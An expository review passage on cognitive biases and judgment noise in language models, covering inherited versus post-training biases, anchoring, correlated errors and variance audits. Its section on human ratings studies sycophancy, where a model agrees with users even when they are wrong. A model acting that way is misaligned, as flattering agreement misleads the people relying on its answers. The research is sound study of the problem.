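After some unrelated tasks, the model read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that Person X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was, on scales from 1 to 7. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4, GPT-4o's were all 2, and Claude's were all 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models condemned Person X for using the same kind of information about men and women that they had just used.

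The charge is weaker than it looks. In an earlier experiment with a doctor and a nurse, both models almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be one, and Person X is wrong. But suppose the man had a 70% chance of being a doctor beforehand and the woman 30%, and that half of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. The chances would then be about 99% for him and 96% for her, and Person X would be right by a small margin.

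Low ratings for accuracy therefore don't contradict the models' other answers. The low ratings for fairness and justice are harder to defend, because a mistaken statement isn't necessarily unjust. Claude gave the lowest possible rating on both scales in all 840 of its sessions.

A pilot study gives better evidence of a double standard. It replaced the doctor with a butcher who had carved a pig, a firefighter who had put out a fire and a construction worker who had poured concrete. People who aren't butchers sometimes carve pigs, so the fact that most butchers are men is relevant. Human participants criticised Person X less in these cases, and did not criticise Person X significantly in the construction worker's case. Both models condemned Person X in all three, and were as harsh about butchers as about higher-status professions.

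Only Claude's disapproval affected how it divided money. In another pilot study, Vitali and Banaji told the models they could give some money to Person X. Claude gave 15 cents to a Person X who had called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors, and nothing to one who had favoured the man. GPT-4o gave them 15 and 14 cents respectively. People had also given less to the Person X who favoured the man.

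## Whether a model's bias was learned from people

A language model can make the same mistake as people without having learned it from them. A bias should meet three conditions to count as inherited:

1. It runs in the same direction as the human bias.
2. It gets stronger or weaker under the same conditions as in people.
3. Researchers can trace it to something people produced, such as the text in the training data or the ratings used in post-training.

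Most of the experiments described so far test only the first condition. The third is the hardest to test, because companies rarely release their training data and retraining a large model several times is very expensive. The best evidence therefore comes from small models whose developers have published their data and methods.

### Other explanations for a human-like answer

A model may favour certain positions in a list. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. All three chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, when random choices would give about 37%. If the usual human answer comes first, this habit will look like a human bias. Shuffling the options would reveal it, just as asking the opposite question reveals a general tendency to say yes.

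A model may also have memorised a famous test, which can hide a bias or, as with the disease problem, produce answers that look like one. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on well-known general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, its index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so it more or less repeated the anchor. The model's anchoring ran in the same direction as people's but depended differently on what it knew. People usually fall between the model's two extremes, because they anchor substantially even when they partly know the answer.

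Post-training can teach a model a rule that produces a similar answer for a different reason. For example, the models described in the previous section that condemned Person X regardless of the profession may have learned to object to any generalisation about men and women.

A model's bias can also depend on the language of the question. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a logic puzzle that usually reveals confirmation bias, only ChatGPT made the typical human error, and only in Russian. In every other combination of model and language, the models were more accurate than the human control group. Because the error appeared in only one model and one language, it looks more like a gap in that model's training than a copy of a widespread human bias.

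Finally, a model's wrong answer may differ from the one people typically give. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, which covers models up to GPT-4, separates typical human errors from other errors on classic reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error more often than any other model tested, but in only 21.7% of its responses. Most of the models' mistakes were not typical human errors.

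### Intuitive errors in early GPT models

The best-known evidence on how such errors develop comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people, using 150 short problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one example, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, the food processor costs $40 more, and the question is how much the rice cooker costs. The answer is $80, but many people subtract 40 from 200 and answer $160. The problems were new versions of classic ones, written for the study so the models could not have memorised the answers.

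| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models began to make the human error, and GPT-3-davinci-003 made it much more often than people did. The error then became rare in ChatGPT.

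Ignorance doesn't explain these errors. Hagendorff and colleagues also asked 50 questions with a false premise, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the premise 72% of the time, even though it answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact separately.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, tested whether the same features of a problem mislead models and people. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from problems like the one about the rice cooker, GPT-3-davinci-003 answered all of them correctly. But without that phrase, the food processor costs $40, and subtracting 40 from 200 is the right method. A model that always subtracts would pass this test, so the result doesn't show that the model was misled in the way people are.

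Hagendorff and Fabi also suggest that models accept false premises because people rarely challenge the questions they are asked, so the training text contains few examples of this. If so, models learned the error from the habit of answering questions in human writing, rather than from the lapse of attention that makes people miss the false premise.

GPT-3-davinci-003 had already received post-training with human feedback, which weakens the occasional claim that post-training made the errors disappear. OpenAI did not publish enough about the later models to show which change mattered. Hagendorff and Fabi found intuitive errors in 56% of BLOOM's answers and 63% of LLaMA's. This is better evidence for inheritance, because both were base models that had learned only from text.

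### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning is a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned versions of the same models.

One test measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. The model first chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. It then chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Both probabilities in the second pair are four times those in the first, so under expected utility theory the choice should stay the same. Many people choose the $4,000 gamble in the first pair and the certain $3,000 in the second. The score is the increase in the share of choices for the $3,000 option from the first pair to the second.

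Another test looked for belief bias, in which people judge an argument's logic by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, "all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. The scores below show how much more often a model recognised an invalid argument when the conclusion was obviously false than when the argument used invented words.

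| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 (instruction tuning) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 (also human feedback) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction tuning) | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Both biases were stronger after tuning in every family. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

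However, a base model with a score near zero isn't necessarily unbiased, because a model that doesn't understand the question and guesses at random will also score near zero. Tuning may have revealed a bias the models had already learned from text, by teaching them to answer such questions. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. They compared the probabilities that base models gave to each possible answer, but usually let tuned models write their answers.

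A third test gave less human-like results. People choosing between two phones are more likely to pick one of them if the shop adds a "decoy", a third phone that is clearly worse than that one but not clearly worse than the other. Flan-T5 scored +0.20 when the decoy should have helped the cheaper product and −0.18 when it should have helped the more expensive one. A human-like effect would be positive in both cases. Flan-T5 may simply have given more weight to the lower price when the list got longer.

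### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the tuning data of two models to separate the effects of pretraining, which produces the base model, from those of tuning. OLMo-7B is normally tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, which contains over 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each base model on each collection separately. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

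If biases come mainly from tuning data, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If they come mainly from pretraining, models with the same base model should have similar scores. The table shows the average distance between the models' lists of 32 scores.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

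Models that shared a base model were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, while models that shared tuning data were about 4% closer. The researchers saw the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

This supports the claim that pretraining matters more than tuning data, but neither effect is large. On a standard measure of clustering, where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. The random seed also changed some biases considerably.

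An effect of pretraining doesn't show that a bias came from people. OLMo and T5 differ in size, internal design and training text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. After its normal tuning, OLMo showed the opposite of the human bias on the certainty effect (−0.13) and on one measure of belief bias (−0.32), while T5 showed the human bias on both (+0.17 and +0.50). Most of the models kept their base model's direction after the swap. If pretraining explains T5's human-like biases, it also explains OLMo's opposite ones, which OLMo can't have acquired by copying people's choices.

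### Suggestions that change a model's answer

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points more strongly to post-training, at least for biases that involve following a cue. The researchers added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. Some cues were opinions, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Others were irrelevant facts, examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply in which the model seemed to have chosen C already. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the answer the cue suggested.

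| Family | Switches, base model | Switches, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts could exaggerate the difference, because a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to abandon. Gupta and colleagues also calculated a rate for OLMo-2 that corrects for this. It rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised tuning, in which the model learns from example responses.

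The base models might still have carried the bias internally without acting on it. To check, the researchers tried to predict from a base model's internal activity which questions its assistant version would get wrong after a cue. For comparison, they made the same prediction from the questions without cues, since the assistant might switch more often on hard questions. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue improved the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The base models therefore showed little sign of carrying the bias internally.

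Qwen's base model behaved differently, possibly because its developers had used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation. If it is right, the base model learned the bias from other models rather than directly from people, and such biases will become harder to trace as more training text comes from models.

These results don't contradict those from the swapping experiment. Post-training could determine whether a bias appears, and the base model could influence which biases become strongest. The two studies also covered mostly different biases, and a tendency to follow a user's suggestion may not have the same source as a preference for guaranteed gains.

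### Biases that come from human ratings

People can also influence a model through the ratings used in post-training. The standard example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Huang and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2023) showing that sycophancy emerges from training on human feedback. The usual explanation is that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training rewards the model for agreeing.

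Even a weak preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that raters compare two answers, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. A common training method gives each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here the difference is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. Training then aims to multiply the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by:

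e^(difference in scores ÷ β)

The setting β limits how far training can move the model from where it started. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, training raises the odds that it agrees with the user to about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, the raters' random inconsistencies cancel out, but their shared preference grows from 55% to 88%.

Sycophancy, however, differs from the raters' own bias. Raters overvalue agreement when they judge answers, and the model learns to supply agreement rather than to overvalue it, much as a salesperson learns to flatter customers without being easily flattered. Human ratings can therefore cause a bias that the raters don't have.

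The bias may also come from sources other than ratings. In OLMo-2, the largest change came during supervised tuning, before the model had learned from any comparisons between answers. The model may have learned from the example responses to give the user's words more weight. This evidence comes from a single model, and ratings may play a larger role in others.

### Whether post-training removes a bias or hides it

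A model that no longer shows a bias on a test may have lost it, or may have learned to avoid it only in situations that resemble the test. One way to tell is to remove whatever helps the model avoid the error.

ChatGPT usually worked through the problems in writing before it answered. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer without an explanation, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4 therefore still had a small tendency toward intuitive errors that its written reasoning had masked, but most of the improvement over GPT-3 did not depend on written reasoning.

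Bias may persist more in tests of prejudice. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who found that models showed little prejudice when asked about it directly. But the same models systematically followed stereotypes when asked to match words with one of two social groups.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found such associations in all ten models tested. The average score on the word test was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status, where 0 means no bias. Models with stronger associations also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Reasoning step by step did not significantly reduce the associations, although *Inference-Time Reasoning* reports that it reduces some kinds of implicit bias.

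Qwen3-8B's errors on Jhang's story problems about base rates suggest that cognitive biases could survive in a similar way. To show that post-training has removed a bias, researchers would need to give the same model unfamiliar versions of the problem both before and after post-training.

### Whether the response is a mistake at all

Looking for the origin of a bias assumes that the model has made an error. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption is often doubtful. He draws on research on bounded rationality, which studies how it makes sense to think with limited time and information. Some researchers in that field believe psychologists have been too quick to call human behaviour biased, a tendency they call the "bias bias". Thorstad makes a similar case about language models and defends three of their alleged biases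 as reasonable, including anchoring when they write computer code. For example, it may be reasonable for a model continuing a program to follow the existing code, even if that code has flaws.

Anchoring is a good test of this argument because we can calculate how much influence a number should have. Suppose a model combines its own guess with a number from the question, and the errors in the two are independent. The most accurate weighted average is:

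estimate = (1 − w) × own guess + w × number in the question

w = variance of own guess ÷ (variance of own guess + variance of the number)

Here each variance is the expected squared error of that source. If the model's own guess doesn't depend on the number in the question, its anchoring index equals w, because moving the anchor by 10 moves the estimate by 10 × w. Suppose the model's own guesses are typically off by 20. The ideal index is then 0.5 if the number comes from a source that is also typically off by 20, and 0.2 if the source is typically off by 40. A random number carries no information, so its ideal index is 0. A model with no information about the quantity except the number in the question should have an index close to 1.

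By this standard, the people who watched the wheel of fortune made a mistake, because their index was 0.36 and should have been 0. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 look reasonable in Jhang's experiment, because numbers from a reliable source moved their estimates much more than random numbers did.

Results for gpt-oss-120b also fit Thorstad's argument. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the quantities were invented and the anchor was the only information the model had, which may explain its apparently extreme anchoring index of about 1. When Jhang asked the same model about real quantities and told it that the anchors were random, its index was about 0.04.

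The argument doesn't justify every case of anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models resist anchors when they are confident, even if they are wrong, and follow them when they are unsure, even if their own answer was accurate. Giving more weight to outside information when unsure is sensible if the information is useful, but it is a mistake if the information is a random number, as it was for the small models that shifted toward the anchors in Valencia-Clavijo's experiment.

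Thorstad accepts that some biases are real, and he regards the framing effects that Talboy and Fuller (2023) found in language models as well supported and undesirable. But those effects match the usual answers to the disease problem. The models may have memorised those answers, so the effects could be a real inconsistency without showing that the models had learned to make decisions as people do.

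## How much a model's judgments vary

The argument predicts that models average away human noise. Whether they do depends partly on whether the researcher repeats the identical prompt, rewords the question, or puts the same question to other models.

### Occasion, level and pattern noise in models

The variation between a model's repeated answers to one prompt is the nearest thing to occasion noise, although it comes from random sampling rather than tiredness or mood. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting the temperature to zero hides this variation more than it removes it, because the model's underlying probabilities stay the same. Answers can still differ at temperature zero, because the hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order and small rounding differences can change a token.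 Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points between runs.

A model's sensitivity to harmless rewording has no exact human counterpart. People react to wording too, but one person can't give ten independent answers to ten paraphrases of a question. A model without memory of earlier conversations can, because it starts afresh each time. In practice, a company that grades essays with a model picks one wording for its instructions and keeps it. That wording may lower every grade a little, as a strict examiner would, and running the same prompt again will never reveal the effect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore objects to measuring a model's reliability by repetition alone, and proposes scoring the same responses under several phrasings of the instructions.

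Differences between models are closer to level and pattern noise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same call transcripts on qualities such as integrity. On average, 34.4% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the calls. The rest came from the models' different averages and their different reactions to particular calls. For integrity, the calls accounted for 13%. Two companies using different models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same text, even if each model gave it the same score every time.

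### People and models on the same task

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared 40 people with 40 simulated sellers from each of three models. Every seller ran 60 auctions and set a reserve price between 0 and 100 in each. If the highest bid reached the reserve price, the item sold for the higher of the reserve price and the second-highest bid.

| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit |
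|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The models earned slightly more than people, and the spread of their prices was a third to a half of the spread of people's prices. The results were similar at every temperature from 0 to 1, so a low temperature doesn't explain the narrower spread.

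However, some of the human spread is a response to the number of bidders rather than noise, because the standard deviations cover all sellers and all rounds. People kept raising their reserve prices as bidders were added, to almost 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26 after four bidders.

Feng and colleagues call the models' strategies rational, but auction theory suggests that their prices were further from the optimum than people's. The best reserve price r doesn't depend on the number of bidders and satisfies:

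r = (1 − F(r)) ÷ f(r)

F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at less than r, and f(r) is the rate at which that probability rises as r increases. The experiment used two distributions of bidders' valuations, for which r is about 42 and 63. Even compared with the lower value, the models' average reserve prices were 19 to 26 too low, while people's were 15 too low. The models' prices were less noisy than people's but more biased. This hardly reduced their profits, because competition between several bidders usually pushes the sale price above the reserve.

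The extra bias did not appear in a second task, which was to decide how many newspapers to order before knowing the demand. The models' orders clustered near the best quantity, while people's orders varied widely and often missed it.

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a business summary of the study, adds that models react more sharply than people to small changes in a situation. The auction results partly support this. GPT-4o raised its average reserve price from 2 with one bidder to 20 or more with several, but all three models then stopped responding to additional bidders, while people continued to adjust their prices.

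In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models each graded the same 15 law exam answers. On the ten answers with clear grading rules, the examiners agreed with one another as well as three leading models did (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The other five answers came from a question for which the rules don't specify how to grade a correct conclusion that leaves out the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently took the strict view. Over all 15 answers, agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three leading models. With only three examiners, the strict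 one could be unusual or could represent a third of the profession. Either way, the models' scores didn't reflect the strict view, much as a majority vote of the examiners would not. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise reports that people disagree on legal questions much more than models do, across model families and prompt variations.

Models can answer each question consistently when it is repeated and still be erratic from one question to the next. In Vitali and Banaji's pilot study, people and models judged whether a man was more likely than a woman to hold a certain job. The table shows how often they gave the answer that Bayes' rule supports.

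| | Butcher | Firefighter | Construction worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36–42% | 36–42% | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 61% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0% | 44% |

People disagreed with one another about equally on all three professions. Claude gave the same answer every time, or nearly every time, for two of them, so an audit of its repeated answers about butchers would have found no noise. But its answers about firefighters changed completely, and nothing in the question obviously explains why.

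Uniform answers to a questionnaire don't guarantee consistent decisions either. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts and models assessed the same disability cases. The models' scores on a measure of intellectual humility had a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 8.1 for the experts. But in both groups, ratings of how well a person functioned were unrelated to decisions about granting benefits.

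### Dividing up the variation

Researchers can compare the sources of variation by having every model answer every prompt many times. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) wrote 10 prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle and ran each prompt 100 times on every one of 12 models. The table shows how much of the variance each source explained.

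| Source of variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

Five of the prompts changed the task's strategy, for example by telling the model to act as a highly creative person, and only four made small changes such as spelling errors, so the 36% is not the effect of harmless rewording. These figures show where variation comes from, but they don't show that it is error, because variety is welcome in brainstorming.

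Messing's study of safety ratings is closer to a noise audit. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, under five wordings of the instructions. The choice of model explained 43.8% of the variance in the judgments. Another 16.7% came from differences in how the models judged particular responses, and 12.4% from differences in how the wording affected each model. The wording's average effect across the models explained less than 0.5%.

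These are shares of the variance in the average safety score, where the effects of random sampling almost cancel out. Repeated ratings of a single response varied considerably. A researcher averaging thousands of ratings can therefore mostly ignore resampling, but it matters when a model assesses one person's application.

The share of variance due to wording also depends on which rewordings count as harmless. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording explained about 3% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the answers were cut off. Including that prompt and scoring its cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

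Small changes to the text a model is judging can also change its verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models short responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. The models decided whether each response pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos or informal spelling to the responses, or removed punctuation, at a level meant to resemble real messages, and counted how often the verdict changed.

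| Judge | Missing punctuation | Typos | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The stronger and newer judges were much steadier. The changes ran mostly in one direction, with switches from "neither" to a named person up to 120 times as common as the reverse. Here too, noise produces bias, so averaging over many misspelled messages would make them look more prejudiced than they are instead of cancelling the errors.

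### Random errors in long reasoning

The strongest evidence against the idea that models are simply quiet comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave each question to a model at least 30 times and split its errors with a version of the error equation, in which variance is the squared noise. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

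For a multiple-choice question, the average answer is a set of probabilities. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Using squared distances, bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The variance is 0.18, so its share is 90%. If the model always chose B, its share would be 0%. Occasional slips count mainly as variance and consistent mistakes as bias. (Hägele and colleagues' main results use a different measure of distance, but squared distance gave similar ones.)

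Variance accounted for a larger share of models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, in tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

Models reason longer on harder questions, which could explain the pattern by itself. So Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer half had a much higher share of variance but about the same accuracy. Difficulty can't explain a difference between answers to the same question, but length may not be the cause either, because a model may write more when an attempt has already gone wrong.

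Larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors were not always more consistent. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell on easy general knowledge questions but stayed level or rose unevenly on the hardest ones. The share rose because bias fell faster than variance, not because total variance increased.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced the share slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Ensembling, which means averaging several answers, worked better. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, so averages of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of single answers, while the bias did not change. Averaging therefore makes a noisy model consistent but leaves it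 biased, as the argument predicts. Averaging is harder to use when a model acts in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action, such as sending a payment, and try again.

These results are compatible with the steady prices in Feng and colleagues' auctions, because a reserve price is one short decision, while a long solution contains thousands of random draws, each of which can affect what follows. Hägele and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so their results show that models can have substantial noise, but not whether models are noisier than people on equally long problems.

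### How raters' taste for familiar text reduces variety

When models vary less than people, post-training is probably part of the reason. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2024) for the finding that preference training concentrates probability on a narrow set of answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also says that models trained on human feedback favor likelier answers and sometimes lose the well-calibrated probabilities of their base models. Such a model would no longer answer like a randomly chosen writer, even at temperature 1.

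Human raters may cause some of this loss. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025; unrelated to the chess experiments) attributes it to "typicality bias", a preference for familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour responses that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because raters share it.

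Under the common training method described in the previous section, such a preference can act like a lower temperature. Suppose raters' scores for equally good answers rise with familiarity:

score = α × ln(base model's probability)

Putting these scores into that method's formula, where β limits how far training can move the model, gives:

new odds = (old odds)^(1 + α ÷ β)

If α and β are both 0.1, training squares the odds. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%, the same result as lowering the temperature to 0.5. With these values, raters would prefer the more familiar answer only 51% of the time, so a human bias too small for most studies to detect could remove a good deal of variety.

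Verbalized sampling is meant to recover that variety without retraining. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one joke according to those probabilities. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, or slightly worse. Real examples also helped when Feng and colleagues showed models the first half of a person's auctions and told them to imitate that person. The variety of the models' prices roughly doubled, though people's prices still varied more.

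Tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models began with more variety than the human data they were meant to match and others began with less, and training on examples moved both groups closer to it. The loss of variety seems to depend on what the training rewards.

### Why a panel of models is less useful than it looks

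Averaging works best when the judges' errors are independent. If each of n judges has the same noise and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the noise of their average is:

noise of the average = noise of one judge × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If each judge has a noise of 20 and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging the judgments of 25 judges reduces the noise to 4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 judgments reduces it only to 14.4, and even an unlimited number of judges would leave 14.1.

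Models' errors are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. In the other, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random mistakes. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies.

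The questions may cause some of this agreement. A tempting wrong option attracts people too, and a mistake in the answer key would make the most accurate models agree on an answer marked wrong. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often people share errors on these questions, so their figures can't show that people are more independent. But they cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

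Shared judgments can also leave some applicants rejected by every firm. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. Human recruiters would also agree to some extent, so the difference from a market with human recruiters would be smaller.

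The best-known evidence on open-ended requests comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 requests and measured their similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

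*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even when two responses to a request expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human responses for comparison.

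The strongest sign of uniformity is how often different models give the same answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues made a plain request to 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river, so someone who consulted all 15 would mostly have got the same idea. This was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and different prompts increased the variety.

Polling several models helps because it removes whatever differs between them. Messing compared models' verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with the votes of human users. A single judge that rated each answer from 1 to 5 agreed with the users 67.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an average over three judges and five wordings.

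### When noise looks like bias

In many bias experiments, researchers ask a model two versions of a question and count how often the answer changes. Some of those changes would have happened even if the versions were identical. If a model has a 90% chance of answering "yes", two identical requests will produce different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who found that 18% of answers changed after rewording could therefore blame the wording even if it had no effect.

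To test whether wording affects a model's answers, researchers first need a repeat baseline, which is how often the answer changes when they ask the identical question twice. If they then reword the question, only changes beyond that rate are evidence that the wording matters.

In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, three of the judges always chose their most likely answer, so random sampling can't explain why their verdicts changed. GPT-5.4 was not one of those three. Its verdicts changed at rates of about 2%, which is what repeating identical requests would produce if it gave its usual verdict 99% of the time. The direction of the changes helps show whether sampling caused them. Resampling should change "neither" to a name about as often as it changes a name to "neither", so it can't produce a large imbalance.

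Comparing average answers is safer than counting changed answers, because random variation doesn't push an average in a particular direction. But averages of a few answers can still differ by chance, and a consistent difference may come from the particular wording rather than the frame. A thorough test of framing would therefore use several wordings of each frame and repeat each prompt several times. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of design, with 10 repetitions of one prompt, 30 wordings at temperature zero, and a separate measure of the differences between models.

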